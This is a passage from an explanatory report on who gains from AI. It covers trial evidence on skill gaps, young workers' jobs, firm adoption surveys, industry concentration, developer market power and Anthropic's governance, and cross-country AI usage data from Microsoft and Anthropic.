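Uptake can't explain the Kenyan result either, because weak and strong owners used the assistant about equally. Imas and Shukla cite the trial but rely on the early draft's explanation, that weaker owners chose harder problems. Their argument still holds after the correction, because their "adoption margin" also includes judgement about which advice to follow. But a term that broad could explain almost any unequal result, and it combines problems that need different remedies. If the problem is uptake, cheaper tools and more encouragement should help.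 In Kenya, encouraging more weak owners to use the assistant would probably have widened the gap.

The Kenyan trial also differs from the office trials in two ways, since the owners chose what to ask and faced open-ended problems with no answer to copy. The second difference may matter more. The consultants in Dell'Acqua and colleagues' study could not choose their task, and AI still led many of them to choose the wrong brand. A better test would let people choose freely among tasks that AI can complete alone. If weaker users still fell behind, free choice would be the cause, and if they caught up, the cause would be having to judge AI's answers.

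One of the best-known studies suggesting that AI favours the most skilled also turned out to be unreliable. In 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported that an AI tool had greatly increased the output of the top scientists at a materials laboratory and done little for the weakest. In 2025, MIT disavowed the paper and said it had no confidence in the data or the findings, so the paper is not evidence for either side.

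### Jobs for young workers

A tool that makes junior employees more productive could still reduce the number who have jobs. If an experienced employee with AI can do the work that used to take an experienced employee and two juniors, the firm may stop hiring juniors.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for this in payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses. But among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. If employment in the less exposed occupations had grown by 10%, for example, a 19% gap would mean that employment in the most exposed ones had fallen by about 11%.

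The gap has widened steadily since the economists first reported it in August 2025, but its cause is disputed. Fortune (2026) reports that critics challenged the findings as soon as they appeared. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. That timing fits more than one explanation, because ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year, after a sharp rise in interest rates had made it more expensive for firms to expand.

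Danish data allow a more direct test because they identify which employers had adopted AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline among young workers in exposed occupations. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not cut young people's jobs any more than other workplaces did, and the estimates are precise enough to rule out even modest differences. This is strong evidence that firms' use of chatbots did not cause the Danish decline, at least up to December 2024.

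The Danish data don't settle what has happened since they were collected. AI agents became much more capable in 2025 and 2026, and the American gap kept growing through those years. Employers that haven't adopted AI could also be hiring less because they expect it to do the work later. If AI is the cause, the people who gain most from it in trials would be losing the jobs in which they could have used it and become experts. Experienced workers would then face less competition from newer ones. Payroll data through 2026 that separate employers by how much they use AI, as the Danish data do, would show whether this is happening.

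## Data on firms that use AI and firms that develop it

In autumn 2026, about a quarter of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI, while payment records suggested that more than half were buying it. The figures cover different firms and are based on different definitions of AI use. The same problem affects comparisons between large and small firms.

### How many firms use AI

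Every two weeks, the Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's analysis of the survey. Use varies widely by industry. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives May 2026 rates of 39.7% in the information sector, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail. Fortune reported in December that more than 60% of computing and publishing firms used AI.

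These rates depend heavily on the wording of the question. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked about AI used "in producing goods or services". It then asked about AI used in any business function, which would include a bakery that writes its adverts with a chatbot. The overall rate jumped from about 10% to about 18% (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). Manufacturing changed most proportionally. Figures in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026) imply that measured use rose from about 5% to 12% of manufacturers and from about 23% to 33% of professional services firms. Professional services firms had seemed nearly five times as likely as manufacturers to use AI, but the new question reduced that to less than three times.

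Later figures may not be comparable either, because an executive order led the Bureau to start, on 19 October 2026, asking about "Super Intelligence or SI" instead of AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*).

Allen compares the Census rate of 18% with two other surveys from late 2025. In one, 41% of workers said they used generative AI in their jobs. In the other, executives' answers implied that 78% of the workforce worked at firms that used AI. Counting workers instead of firms raises the figure because large firms use AI more. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers. If all of these firms used AI and no others did, the rate would be 0.9% when counting firms and 56% when counting the workers they employ.

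Allen thinks this explains a large share of the difference between 18% and 78%. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* weights the Census answers by employment and gets only 32%, so most of the difference must come from something else. Executives may know more about their firm's use of AI than whoever fills in the Census form, or they may feel pressure to say they use it.

The payment figure comes from Ramp, which handles companies' spending. It covers only the firms in Ramp's own records, 55.9% of which paid for AI in September (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026). FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) presents it as more than half of all businesses, but the firms in Ramp's records may be quicker than most to buy new software. The measure also counts a cheap subscription the same as a large contract and leaves out the use of free chatbots.

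### Large and small firms

Willison averaged six successive Census surveys, ending in early October 2026, for firms of each size.

| Employees | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| 1–4 | 23.3% |
| 5–9 | 21.1% |
| 10–19 | 22.1% |
| 20–49 | 23.8% |
| 50–99 | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

AI use varies with firm size mainly among firms with 50 or more employees. In September 2025, under the old wording, the rates ranged from about 7% to 13% and were highest among the largest firms. The ratio of the highest rate to the lowest has stayed just under 2, while the gap has grown from about 6 percentage points to 20. Part of that growth comes from the new wording, which raised the rates at every size.

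As Allen notes, a large firm can also answer yes more easily because one team's use may be enough. Suppose every worker in the country has a 1% chance of using AI in a way that their firm would report. A firm with 4 workers would then have a 4% chance of answering yes, and a firm with 250 workers would have a 92% chance. The real gap is much smaller, so the survey is not evidence that people at large firms use AI more. *How Organizations Use AI* found that people at large firms use ChatGPT's business version less.

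In *Digital technology diffusion in the age of AI*, Calvino, Costa and Haerle (2026) found that larger firms in 15 OECD countries used AI and four other digital technologies more than smaller firms did, and that the mix of sectors did not explain the difference. Education, computing skills and earlier investment in digital technology all mattered.

Large firms generally lead in AI use, but young firms are an exception. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that AI use was higher at younger firms, which tend to be small, and at more productive firms.

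The Census survey covers 15 business functions, such as finance, marketing and customer service. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer of them.

### Whether AI made adopters more productive

Firms that adopt AI often already differ from other firms, so they might have pulled ahead without it. A simple comparison between users and non-users can't separate the effect of AI from the effect of those existing differences.

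In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues try to separate AI's effect on productivity from the existing strengths of the firms that adopt it. Using data on more than 12,000 European and American firms, they assigned each European firm the adoption rate of similar American firms and used that rate to estimate AI's effect. A well-run Spanish toolmaker might adopt AI because it is well run, but its management can't affect how many American toolmakers do so. The researchers estimate that adoption raises output per worker by 4% without reducing employment. The estimate could still be wrong if a worldwide boom in an industry led American firms to adopt AI and also made European firms more productive.

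Executives report much smaller effects. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years. Tabarrok reports that in the Census data, similarly, 95.7% of firms said AI had not changed their total employment in the past six months, and that firm size made little difference. An executive might not notice a 4% gain or might credit it to something else, so these surveys don't refute the European estimate, but they make a large early advantage for adopters unlikely.

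Even if the 4% gain is right, unequal uptake alone would have widened the productivity gap between large and small firms very little so far. At the October adoption rates, a 4% gain for every adopter would raise average productivity by 1.6% among firms with at least 250 employees and by 0.9% among firms with 1 to 4. The productivity of the large firms relative to the small ones would rise by about 0.7%. Large firms would pull far ahead only if each large adopter gained much more than each small one, or if uptake became much more unequal.

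### Whether AI concentrates industries

The main evidence that AI helps the largest firms dominate their industries predates ChatGPT. Babina and colleagues (2024) studied listed American companies from 2010 to 2018 and found that large firms were more likely to invest in AI and to grow as they did so. Sales also became more concentrated in industries where the share of AI workers rose faster. In those years, using AI usually meant hiring specialists to build a system, which small firms could rarely afford.

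Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) tested whether this still holds in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?*, a draft paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. They measured a firm's AI investment by the share of its job advertisements that asked for AI skills. For nearly 90 industries, they compared growth in that share with changes in the leading firm's share of sales. They also looked at firms' markups over costs. The table shows the changes associated with a one-standard-deviation larger rise in the share of job advertisements asking for AI skills.

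| Change in the industry | 2010–2018 | 2019–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading firm's share of sales | 8.1 percentage points higher | 0.1 points higher |
| Average markup | About 5% higher | About 4% higher |

The later figure for the leading firm's share is uncertain by almost 3 points either way, so the association in that period is very unlikely to be as strong as the earlier one. Neither column proves that AI caused anything. Firooz and colleagues compared industries within the same broad sector and adjusted for their initial sales, employment and wages, but not for whether the leading firm was already gaining share. The largest American firms had been gaining share since long before AI.

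The measure also relies on job advertisements, so it may miss a firm that buys a chatbot for every employee but hires no machine-learning engineers. The sales data cover only listed companies, so they would omit a private start-up even if it took customers from all of those companies.

Firooz and colleagues explain the change with a model in which firms pay a fixed cost to adopt AI. Large firms adopt first. When AI improves or gets cheaper, large firms use more of it and win sales from everyone else, but smaller firms also find it worthwhile to adopt and win some of the sales back.

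Suppose one large firm sells 100 units and ten small firms sell 10 each, giving the large firm half the market. AI raises a user's sales by 20%. If only the large firm uses it, its share rises to 54.5%. If five of the small firms also adopt it, the large firm's share falls to 52.2%, and if all ten do, it returns to 50%. Adoption by every firm undoes the large firm's gain but leaves the market no more equal than it was before AI.

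In the model, concentration peaks when about 15% of firms use AI. Firooz and colleagues put the current American rate at about 18%, so they expect further adoption to reduce concentration. The October rate of 24.6% is further past the peak. But the peak's position is uncertain because several of the model's settings are assumed and have no agreed value. When Firooz and colleagues fitted the model to American data, it also produced an adoption rate of 15.2%, almost exactly at the peak, instead of 18%.

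The prediction also requires small firms to keep adopting AI. The Census Bureau found that AI use grew from December 2025 to May 2026 among firms with at least 20 employees but did not clearly change among smaller ones. Use among the smallest firms then rose from under 20% in May to about 23% in October.

Firooz and colleagues cite a possible explanation for why large firms lost their advantage. Mihet, Rishabh and Gomes (2026) found that cheaper computing, such as Amazon's cloud services, helped large firms that had a lot of data to process. They found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, helped smaller firms that had used little AI. A firm that rents a language model benefits from training data it didn't have to collect.

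### Using AI and developing it

Firms that develop AI show clearer signs of market power than firms that only use it. *Competition in the age of AI* (OECD, July 2026) examines the two groups separately, using several firm-level datasets. It also separates generative AI, which produces text, images or code, from other kinds, such as systems that forecast demand.

Firms that adopted other kinds of AI did not gain significantly more market power. For generative AI, the OECD paper looked at exposure, meaning how much of a firm's work the technology could affect. The results suggest opportunities for smaller firms and advantages for firms with stronger existing capabilities. Exposure is weak evidence, though, because a firm may not use a technology that suits its work.

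Sales were more concentrated in industries where a few firms accounted for most AI innovation. Firms with AI patents raised their markups faster, especially in information and communications technology, where AI is often the product. These are associations too, and causation could run the other way, because a company with high markups can afford more research.

The OECD's finding on users may differ from the rising markups that Firooz and colleagues found because the two papers measure AI differently. Firooz and colleagues use job advertisements for AI specialists, and hiring specialists is closer to developing AI than to renting it. If so, both papers fit the idea that firms gain market power from AI they own and rivals can't buy. Bessen found this for earlier software, and Chen and Meng's model assumes it.

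Markups also affect who captures the gain. In Firooz and colleagues' model, cheaper AI lowers costs for the firms that use it, but those firms don't pass all of the saving on to customers. Markups can therefore keep rising while concentration falls.

### New firms

AI could help people start firms that compete with established ones. The OECD argues that AI may let small teams do work that used to take a larger, highly skilled workforce. Allen cites Dinlersoz, Dogan and Zolas (2024), who found a jump in AI-related business formation in 2023, just after ChatGPT's launch.

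The Census figures by firm size cover only businesses with employees, so they leave out new firms whose founders use AI instead of hiring anyone. A jump in new firms also doesn't mean that incumbents lost customers, since most of them may have closed or stayed tiny.

*Competition in the age of AI* found many AI start-ups and plenty of venture capital to fund them, but also that large incumbents often bought these start-ups. Such a sale can make the founders rich while preserving or strengthening the incumbent's position.

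### Claims that a fifth of firms take most of the gains

Some consultancies claim that about a fifth of firms take most of the gains from AI. Even if that is accurate, it doesn't show that AI favours firms that were already strong.

A small share of firms would receive most of the monetary gains from almost any change that raised output across the economy. American firms with at least 50 employees make up 5% of firms and employ about 73% of workers. If output per worker were the same everywhere and AI raised every firm's output by 1%, those firms would receive about 73% of the gains, but the ratio of large firms' output to small firms' output would not change.

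Counting each firm equally doesn't solve the problem. McKinsey reported in August 2026 that 37% of companies saw any effect from AI on operating profit. If all of those effects were positive and equally large, 20% of companies would still have 54% of the gains, because most companies hadn't gained anything yet. Gains from any technology partway through its spread would be concentrated in the same way.

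The surveys behind such claims also depend on what respondents say about their own organisations. McKinsey's 2026 survey, as Benaich describes it, had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries, 36% of whom worked at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. Nearly nine in ten said that their organisation regularly used AI. One person answers for a whole company, and a manager who championed its AI project may overstate the results. McKinsey weights the answers by each country's contribution to world GDP, but this can't correct for which companies and managers chose to reply.

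Sorting firms by how much they gained can also guarantee a survey's result. The top fifth will always look better than the rest, and whatever those firms have in common will look like the cause. A fair test would rank firms by their size or profit before they adopted AI, then compare each group's later growth with that of similar firms that didn't adopt it.

### Concentration among developers and their suppliers

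Competition among model developers has increased in some ways. The number of developers of general language models rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026, according to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*. Over three years, the number of developers offering the best performance available at a given price rose from 2 to 8, and each usually held that position for only a few months. Truth on the Market's *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't* argues that the evidence does not yet support predictions of monopoly, and that lasting market power has been hard to find.

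Customers, however, mostly use a few products. *The AI Boom Is Following a Familiar Script*, by the consultancy Fideres, estimates that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini accounted for about 85% of the use of consumer models in 2025 and about 91% in 2026. The number of developers can therefore grow while three companies account for most consumer use. Rivals that are nearly as good limit what the leaders can charge, but a company that millions of people rely on every day has influence over them even if its prices are low.

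Fideres also cites the economists Korinek and Vipra (2024), who expect generative AI to follow earlier digital platforms, where many companies competed at first but one or two came to dominate. Economies of scale are an important reason to expect this. Suppose a developer spends $1.2 billion a year on training models and $60 a year on serving each customer. To break even, it has to charge each customer $72 a year if it has 100 million customers, but $180 if it has 10 million.

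Customers can easily switch between models, which limits the leading developer's advantage. But developers must keep paying to train new models, and this drives out smaller rivals. Fast progress can therefore make the leader's position less secure while reducing the number of companies able to challenge it.

Developers' suppliers are more concentrated. According to the OECD brief, three companies had 74% of the world cloud market in 2023, and Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the chips used to train and run most AI models. The five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on buildings and equipment in 2025 and are forecast to spend $660 billion in 2026. A new developer can rent computing power instead, but often from a company that develops rival models.

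Skilled staff are another scarce resource. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses about 535 million employment records to trace moves between firms in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia. In 2010, the 10% of firms that hired the most people from AI jobs at other firms made 55.8% of such hires. By 2022, the top 10% made 73%. AI recruitment was still less concentrated than other recruitment, where the top 10% made about 83% of hires.

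Li and colleagues also tested whether leads in recruitment compound, and found that in the United States leads in recruiting AI workers do, but only slightly. A firm that had recruited twice as many AI workers as another tended to attract about 2.06 times as many new ones, compared with 1.95 times for other workers. The leading firms also changed more often in the AI network, where 73% of the most central American firms kept their place from one year to the next, compared with 91% in the network for other workers. The data stop in 2022, before the boom in generative AI, so competition for staff may look different now.

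### Who controls a developer

Shareholders in an AI developer may have very little say in what it does. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026, and Fortune described its structure that month. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold Anthropic's stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by a company they own.

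The co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and they can do so without losing that vote. They would lose it if fewer than three of them remained in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, although the company can amend it.

Under this arrangement, profits could go to thousands of shareholders and to charities while a small group still decided what to build and who could use it. Data on who earns money from AI would not show that group's power. Anthropic can turn down profitable business that it considers dangerous without shareholders overruling it, but if the founders or trustees made bad decisions, shareholders could do little to stop them.

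### Who keeps the gains

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported in November. It therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar its customers paid, and investors covered most of the difference.

OpenAI could have made money on each answer it sold and still reported this loss, because developers also spend heavily on research and on training future models. If serving customers cost $6 billion of the $20.9 billion total, for example, OpenAI would have made $4 billion on its current products and spent $14.9 billion on everything else. Investors may be paying for a lead they expect to be profitable later. Much of the spending goes to the companies that supply chips and computing power.

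Some companies are saving money by replacing freelancers with AI. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) tracked thousands of companies' spending on AI providers and on websites for hiring freelancers from 2021 to 2025. Companies that switched spent less on AI than they had spent on freelancers. Those that had spent the largest share of their budgets on freelancers were the most likely to switch.

For now, customers seem to be getting more of the gain from AI than OpenAI is, although most executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues had not yet seen any effect on productivity. Falling prices and competition between developers help customers keep their share, but that could change if fewer developers survive.

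In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton study what happens when AI suppliers have market power. In their model, firms decide whether to buy imported AI, which lowers their costs but displaces some workers and reduces their wages. The price of the AI affects who gains from it. Suppose a firm pays a worker $100 for a job that AI can do, and running the AI costs the developer $10. If competition holds the price at $10, the firm replaces the worker, saves $90 and may pass some of that on to its customers. If a single developer can charge $95, the firm still replaces the worker but saves only $5, and the developer keeps $85.

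## Data on countries

People in richer countries use AI more, on average, than people in poorer ones. It is harder to tell whether the difference is growing, because nobody surveys the whole world regularly. Most of the evidence comes from two companies' records. Microsoft estimates the share of each country's working-age people who use generative AI, and Anthropic measures how much each country uses Claude.

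### How the two measures work

Microsoft starts with Windows users who share data about what they do on their computers. As Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, the company counts how many of them visit a list of AI sites such as ChatGPT and Gemini, then scales the result up to everyone aged 15 to 64:

share using AI = share of Microsoft users who use AI × desktop factor × mobile factor

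It then subtracts an estimate of how many people it has counted twice, once on a computer and once on a phone.

The desktop factor depends on how many computers and tablets a country has per person. The country with the fewest gets 0.1, and a country that has more per person than about 90% of the others gets 1. If 30% of Windows users in both countries use AI, the first gets a desktop estimate of 3% and the second 30%. Those estimates may be about right, but richer countries have more computers, so the formula itself creates some of the link between income and AI use. Misra and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.83 between the two, where 1 would mean that countries ranked in the same order on both.

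The mobile factor assumes that people split their AI use between phones and computers as they split the rest of their web use. Misra and colleagues say this assumption is difficult to check. The assumption matters most in poor countries, where many people have only a phone.

Where few users share their data, as in parts of Europe, Microsoft blends the country's figure with the world average. Suppose 40% of the users who share data in a country use AI, the world average is 20%, and users there share data at half the usual rate. Microsoft would then estimate the country's figure at 30%. As a result, countries with unusually high or low AI use appear closer to the average than they are.

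Anthropic calculates an index of Claude use by dividing a country's share of all use by its share of the working-age population. Denmark's score of 2.1 means that people there use Claude about twice as much as its population would suggest. The index comes from a sample of a million conversations in one week. It counts conversations, so one person who has fifty counts as much as fifty people who have one each. The index is also relative, so if every country doubled its use of Claude, every score would stay the same.

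### The gap between North and South

Microsoft groups countries into a Global North and a Global South, roughly the richer and poorer countries. The table combines figures from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) and *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) and, for the latest quarter, from a news report, ITHome's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%* (2026). The last two columns are calculated from the others.

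| Period | North | South | Absolute gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 points | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 points | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes this as a widening divide, and the absolute gap did widen. Out of every 1,000 working-age people, the North had 98 more AI users than the South at the start and 126 more at the end. But use grew by about a quarter in both, so the ratio between them hardly changed.

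A widening absolute gap is also normal at this stage. New technologies tend to spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again once most people have them. Suppose use in the North rises from 10% to 30%, 60%, 85% and 95%, and the South follows the same path one step later. The gap grows from 20 points to 30, then shrinks to 25 and then 10.

The figures allow a rough test of whether the South is simply late in adopting AI. If both groups were on the standard S-shaped (logistic) curve and the South's delay stayed the same, about 17% of its working-age people would have been using AI by the second quarter of 2026. The actual figure was 16.2%, which suggests the delay grew slightly, but errors in the data could easily produce a difference that small.

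AI reached poorer countries quickly. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, middle-income countries accounted for half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch, whereas the internet took about 20 years to reach lower-income countries. But middle-income countries have about three-quarters of the world's people, so their share of the traffic was smaller than their share of the population.

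User counts also don't measure how much each person uses AI. OpenAI's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) compares how much people use its models' "thinking capabilities", which handle complex work with many steps. Among more than 70 countries with the highest ChatGPT use, some used these capabilities three times as much per person as others, and income alone didn't explain the difference. The typical heavy user relied on them about seven times as much as the typical user. Comin and Mestieri similarly found that earlier technologies reached poor countries faster over time, but the gap in how intensively people used them didn't close.

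### Claude use and national income

Anthropic found that a country with 1% higher GDP per head uses Claude about 0.7% more per head. If that relationship holds, a country twice as rich would use it about 62% more per head, and one ten times as rich about five times as much. Claude use is therefore very unequal across countries, but less so than income.

The two series show quite different gaps between the same countries. Germany's GDP per head is about 22 times India's. Anthropic's relationship between GDP and Claude use would imply about nine times as much Claude use per head in Germany, but in Microsoft's 2025 estimates, the share of working-age people who use AI is less than twice as high in Germany (26.5%) as in India (14.2%). One reason may be that Anthropic counts conversations while Microsoft counts people. Claude may also appeal especially to people in rich countries.

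Between August and November 2025, Anthropic saw no sign that use per person was becoming more or less equal across countries. By February 2026, the 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48% of population-adjusted use, up from 45%. The adjustment gives a small country the same weight as a large one with the same use per person.

Among American states, by contrast, use became more even. From August 2025 to February 2026, the top five states' share of use per person fell from 30% to 24%. Anthropic first estimated that all states would reach roughly equal use in two to five years, then revised this to five to nine years. Some of the early convergence may have been noise. A state with an unusually high August sample would probably look more ordinary in November, even if nobody there had changed their habits. When Anthropic adjusted for this, convergence looked slower but didn't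 disappear.

States also face far fewer obstacles than countries do. They share a language, a currency and a payment system, and most of their residents are online. The share of workers in computing and mathematical jobs accounts for nearly two-thirds of the differences in uptake between states. The contrast with countries suggests that gaps in uptake can close fairly quickly where people already have similar access, but six months is a short time to judge by.

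In January 2026, the Financial Times reported Anthropic's findings under a headline about AI deepening inequality. *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) criticised both the headline and Anthropic's claim that income explains differences in use.

Its objection to the headline is right, because Anthropic had not estimated AI's effect on any country's wages, output or growth. People in a country with little Claude use may prefer ChatGPT or a local product. The country figures also come from the consumer version of Claude, where only 46% of use is for work, compared with 74% in the service that businesses build into their own software. At best, the index measures access to one product and its uptake. It can't show what countries gain from that product or how much of the gain they keep.

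The statistical objection is weaker. The critic divided countries into three income bands and found that among middle-income countries, income explained only about 17% of the variation in Claude use. But income always explains less of the variation among countries with similar incomes, just as age predicts height much less well among children aged 9 and 10 than among children aged 2 to 16. The result does show that income doesn't determine a middle-income country's use of Claude, and that education, connections and language may matter more, but income could still be important across the whole range from poor to rich countries.

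The critic also says Anthropic should have left out the Seychelles, an extreme outlier. Anthropic's report says the company did, because much of the traffic from there was abusive. The critic calculated that from August to November 2025, median Claude use grew by 26% in high-income countries, 14% in middle-income countries and 22% in low-income ones. Those figures, like the ones Anthropic published in March, fit a growing gap slightly better than a shrinking one.

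### Chinese and open-weight models

Neither series covers China well. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude there, and Microsoft has limited data from Russia and Iran and, to some extent, from China. Microsoft's 2025 list of AI sites included DeepSeek, Baidu's ERNIE Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen, but not ByteDance's Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots. Counting visits to known sites also misses people who run an open-weight model on their own computers or use one inside another company's app.

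Even with these gaps, Microsoft's data show a sharp rise in AI use in China after the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a free chatbot and an open-weight model in January 2025. Misra and colleagues estimate that the share of China's working-age people using AI rose within months from 8% to 20%, or more than 195 million people, while the American share stayed at about 25%.

Microsoft estimates DeepSeek's share of the AI market at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. The Chinese figure is probably too high if the count leaves out a large rival. DeepSeek's use in Africa was an estimated two to four times as high as in other regions, helped by promotion and by partnerships with Chinese companies such as Huawei. Users there didn't need a credit card or a subscription, and DeepSeek was available in several countries where American services were restricted.

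Missing Chinese users could noticeably affect the comparison between North and South. If Microsoft counts China as part of the Global South, China has nearly a quarter of the South's working-age people. If the true Chinese rate were 10 points higher than Microsoft's estimate, the South's average would rise by more than 2 points, and the gap in the second quarter of 2026 would shrink from 12.6 points to a little over 10, which is still wide. But if people in China are moving to apps that Microsoft can't see, the estimated trend in the gap could be wrong as well as its size.

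### Countries that use more AI than their income predicts

In the second quarter of 2026, 73.3% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and 64.3% in Singapore used AI, according to Microsoft data reported by the Thai news agency InfoQuest in September 2026. The United States came 21st with 33.0%, although it leads the world in developing frontier models.

Wealth doesn't explain the size of these leads. In Misra and colleagues' 2025 figures, Singapore and Qatar had similar GDP per head, but 59% of working-age people used AI in Singapore and 36% in Qatar. Jordan was slightly poorer than Indonesia but had more than twice its rate of use (25% against 12%). Jordan's rate was also close to the United States' rate of 26%.

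Microsoft credits government policy for the UAE's lead. The UAE appointed a minister for AI in 2017, five years before ChatGPT was released. It also published a national strategy and began using AI in public services. In a 2025 survey, about 67% of people there trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States.

This explanation is plausible, but Microsoft looked for it after it knew which countries led, and it sells AI products that such policies promote. A better test would compare countries that adopted similar strategies with otherwise similar countries that didn't. The UAE and Singapore are also small, rich and well connected. Policy may produce large differences among countries that can already afford AI, but these two cases don't show that a poor country could get the same result with the same policies.

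### Barriers to use

In the first-quarter report, Microsoft set out what people need before they can use AI.

| Share of people who | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Have electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Have internet access | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| Have basic digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
| Use AI | 27.5% | 15.4% |

Among people with internet access, about 31% use AI in the Global North and 23% in the Global South. The North's rate is then about 1.3 times the South's, compared with about 1.8 times when people without access are included, so unequal internet access could account for more than half of the relative difference.

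Misra and colleagues found that in the 15 countries with the least internet access, 23% of people online used AI, compared with 20% in other countries. In Zambia, 12% of the whole working-age population used AI, but 34% of those online did. Misra and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle in such countries is a lack of internet access, not a lack of interest.

They also warn that the next people to get online may differ from those already online. The first people online in a poor country tend to be its richer, better-educated city dwellers. If the next Zambians to get online used AI at half the rate of those already online, connecting everyone would raise the national rate from 12% to about 23%, instead of 34%.

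The figures for people online can also be badly wrong where data are scarce. Microsoft had too little data on Burundi, so it assigned the country an East African average of 6.4%. Dividing that by Burundi's very low rate of internet access suggests that 55% of people online there use AI, a higher share than in France or Norway. Misra and colleagues left countries like this out of their group of 15.

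People who have electricity may not have a reliable supply. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak electricity among the obstacles to AI across regions, along with poor connections, data, skills, management and institutions. A farmer whose phone works for only a few hours a day may be counted as having both electricity and the internet.

Language can also be a barrier. English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, according to the World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, and there is much less text for training models in the languages of low- and middle-income countries. But model developers can reduce this barrier. GPT-3.5 scored 70% in English and 50% in Japanese on a standard test of general knowledge, while GPT-5 scored 85% and 87% on a harder version.

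People in South Korea seem to have responded to such improvements. On a benchmark based on the Korean university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o 75 and GPT-5 100. The share of working-age Koreans using AI rose from 25.9% in the first half of 2025 to 40.6% a year later. Microsoft credits the improved models, new government policies and a craze for making cartoon-style pictures with ChatGPT. All three came at about the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Korean and Japanese also have plenty of written text and many speakers who can pay for AI. Developers have less commercial reason to put the same effort into Yoruba.

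Price is a much greater obstacle in poorer countries. A chatbot subscription at $20 a month costs $240 a year, which is about 0.4% of GDP per head in Germany, 10% in India and 19% in Ethiopia. Free versions help, but they usually limit how much people can use them or which model they get. Anthropic found that people in poorer countries used Claude relatively more for coursework, and suggests this may be partly because coursework suits a free account better than complex professional work does. So price probably keeps people in poor countries from frontier AI more than from AI in general.

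The World Bank recommends "small AI" for places where electricity, computing power and internet connections are limited. These are cheap tools for particular jobs, such as giving farming advice by text message. They could bring expertise to people who have none, which is what helped novices most in the trials. But they don't provide access to frontier AI. A country that relied on them could improve its clinics and still have nothing to match a rival's best models in a negotiation or a cyberattack.

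### Forecasts of growth

The United Nations Development Programme expects wealthy nations to get most of the gains from AI unless governments act, and compares the danger to the "Great Divergence" of the industrial revolution (Khabarsewa, *AI's impact could worsen gaps between world's rich and poor*, 2025). The World Bank sounds more optimistic, saying AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century.

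The two differ less than they seem to, because both depend on what governments do. In *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026), the World Bank says its promise depends on swift action on electricity, connectivity, skills and the quality of institutions, which poor countries have struggled to improve for decades. The "decade" describes what is possible and is not a forecast.

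The World Bank also estimates that generative AI could automate 14.2% of jobs in high-income countries but only 4.5% in low- and middle-income ones. Workers in poor countries therefore face less immediate danger of losing their jobs to AI, but their employers also have less work to hand over to it and so may save less money. The World Bank expects the larger gains in poor countries to come from work that nobody does now, such as diagnosing patients where there are no specialists. Estimates based on existing jobs would miss those gains.

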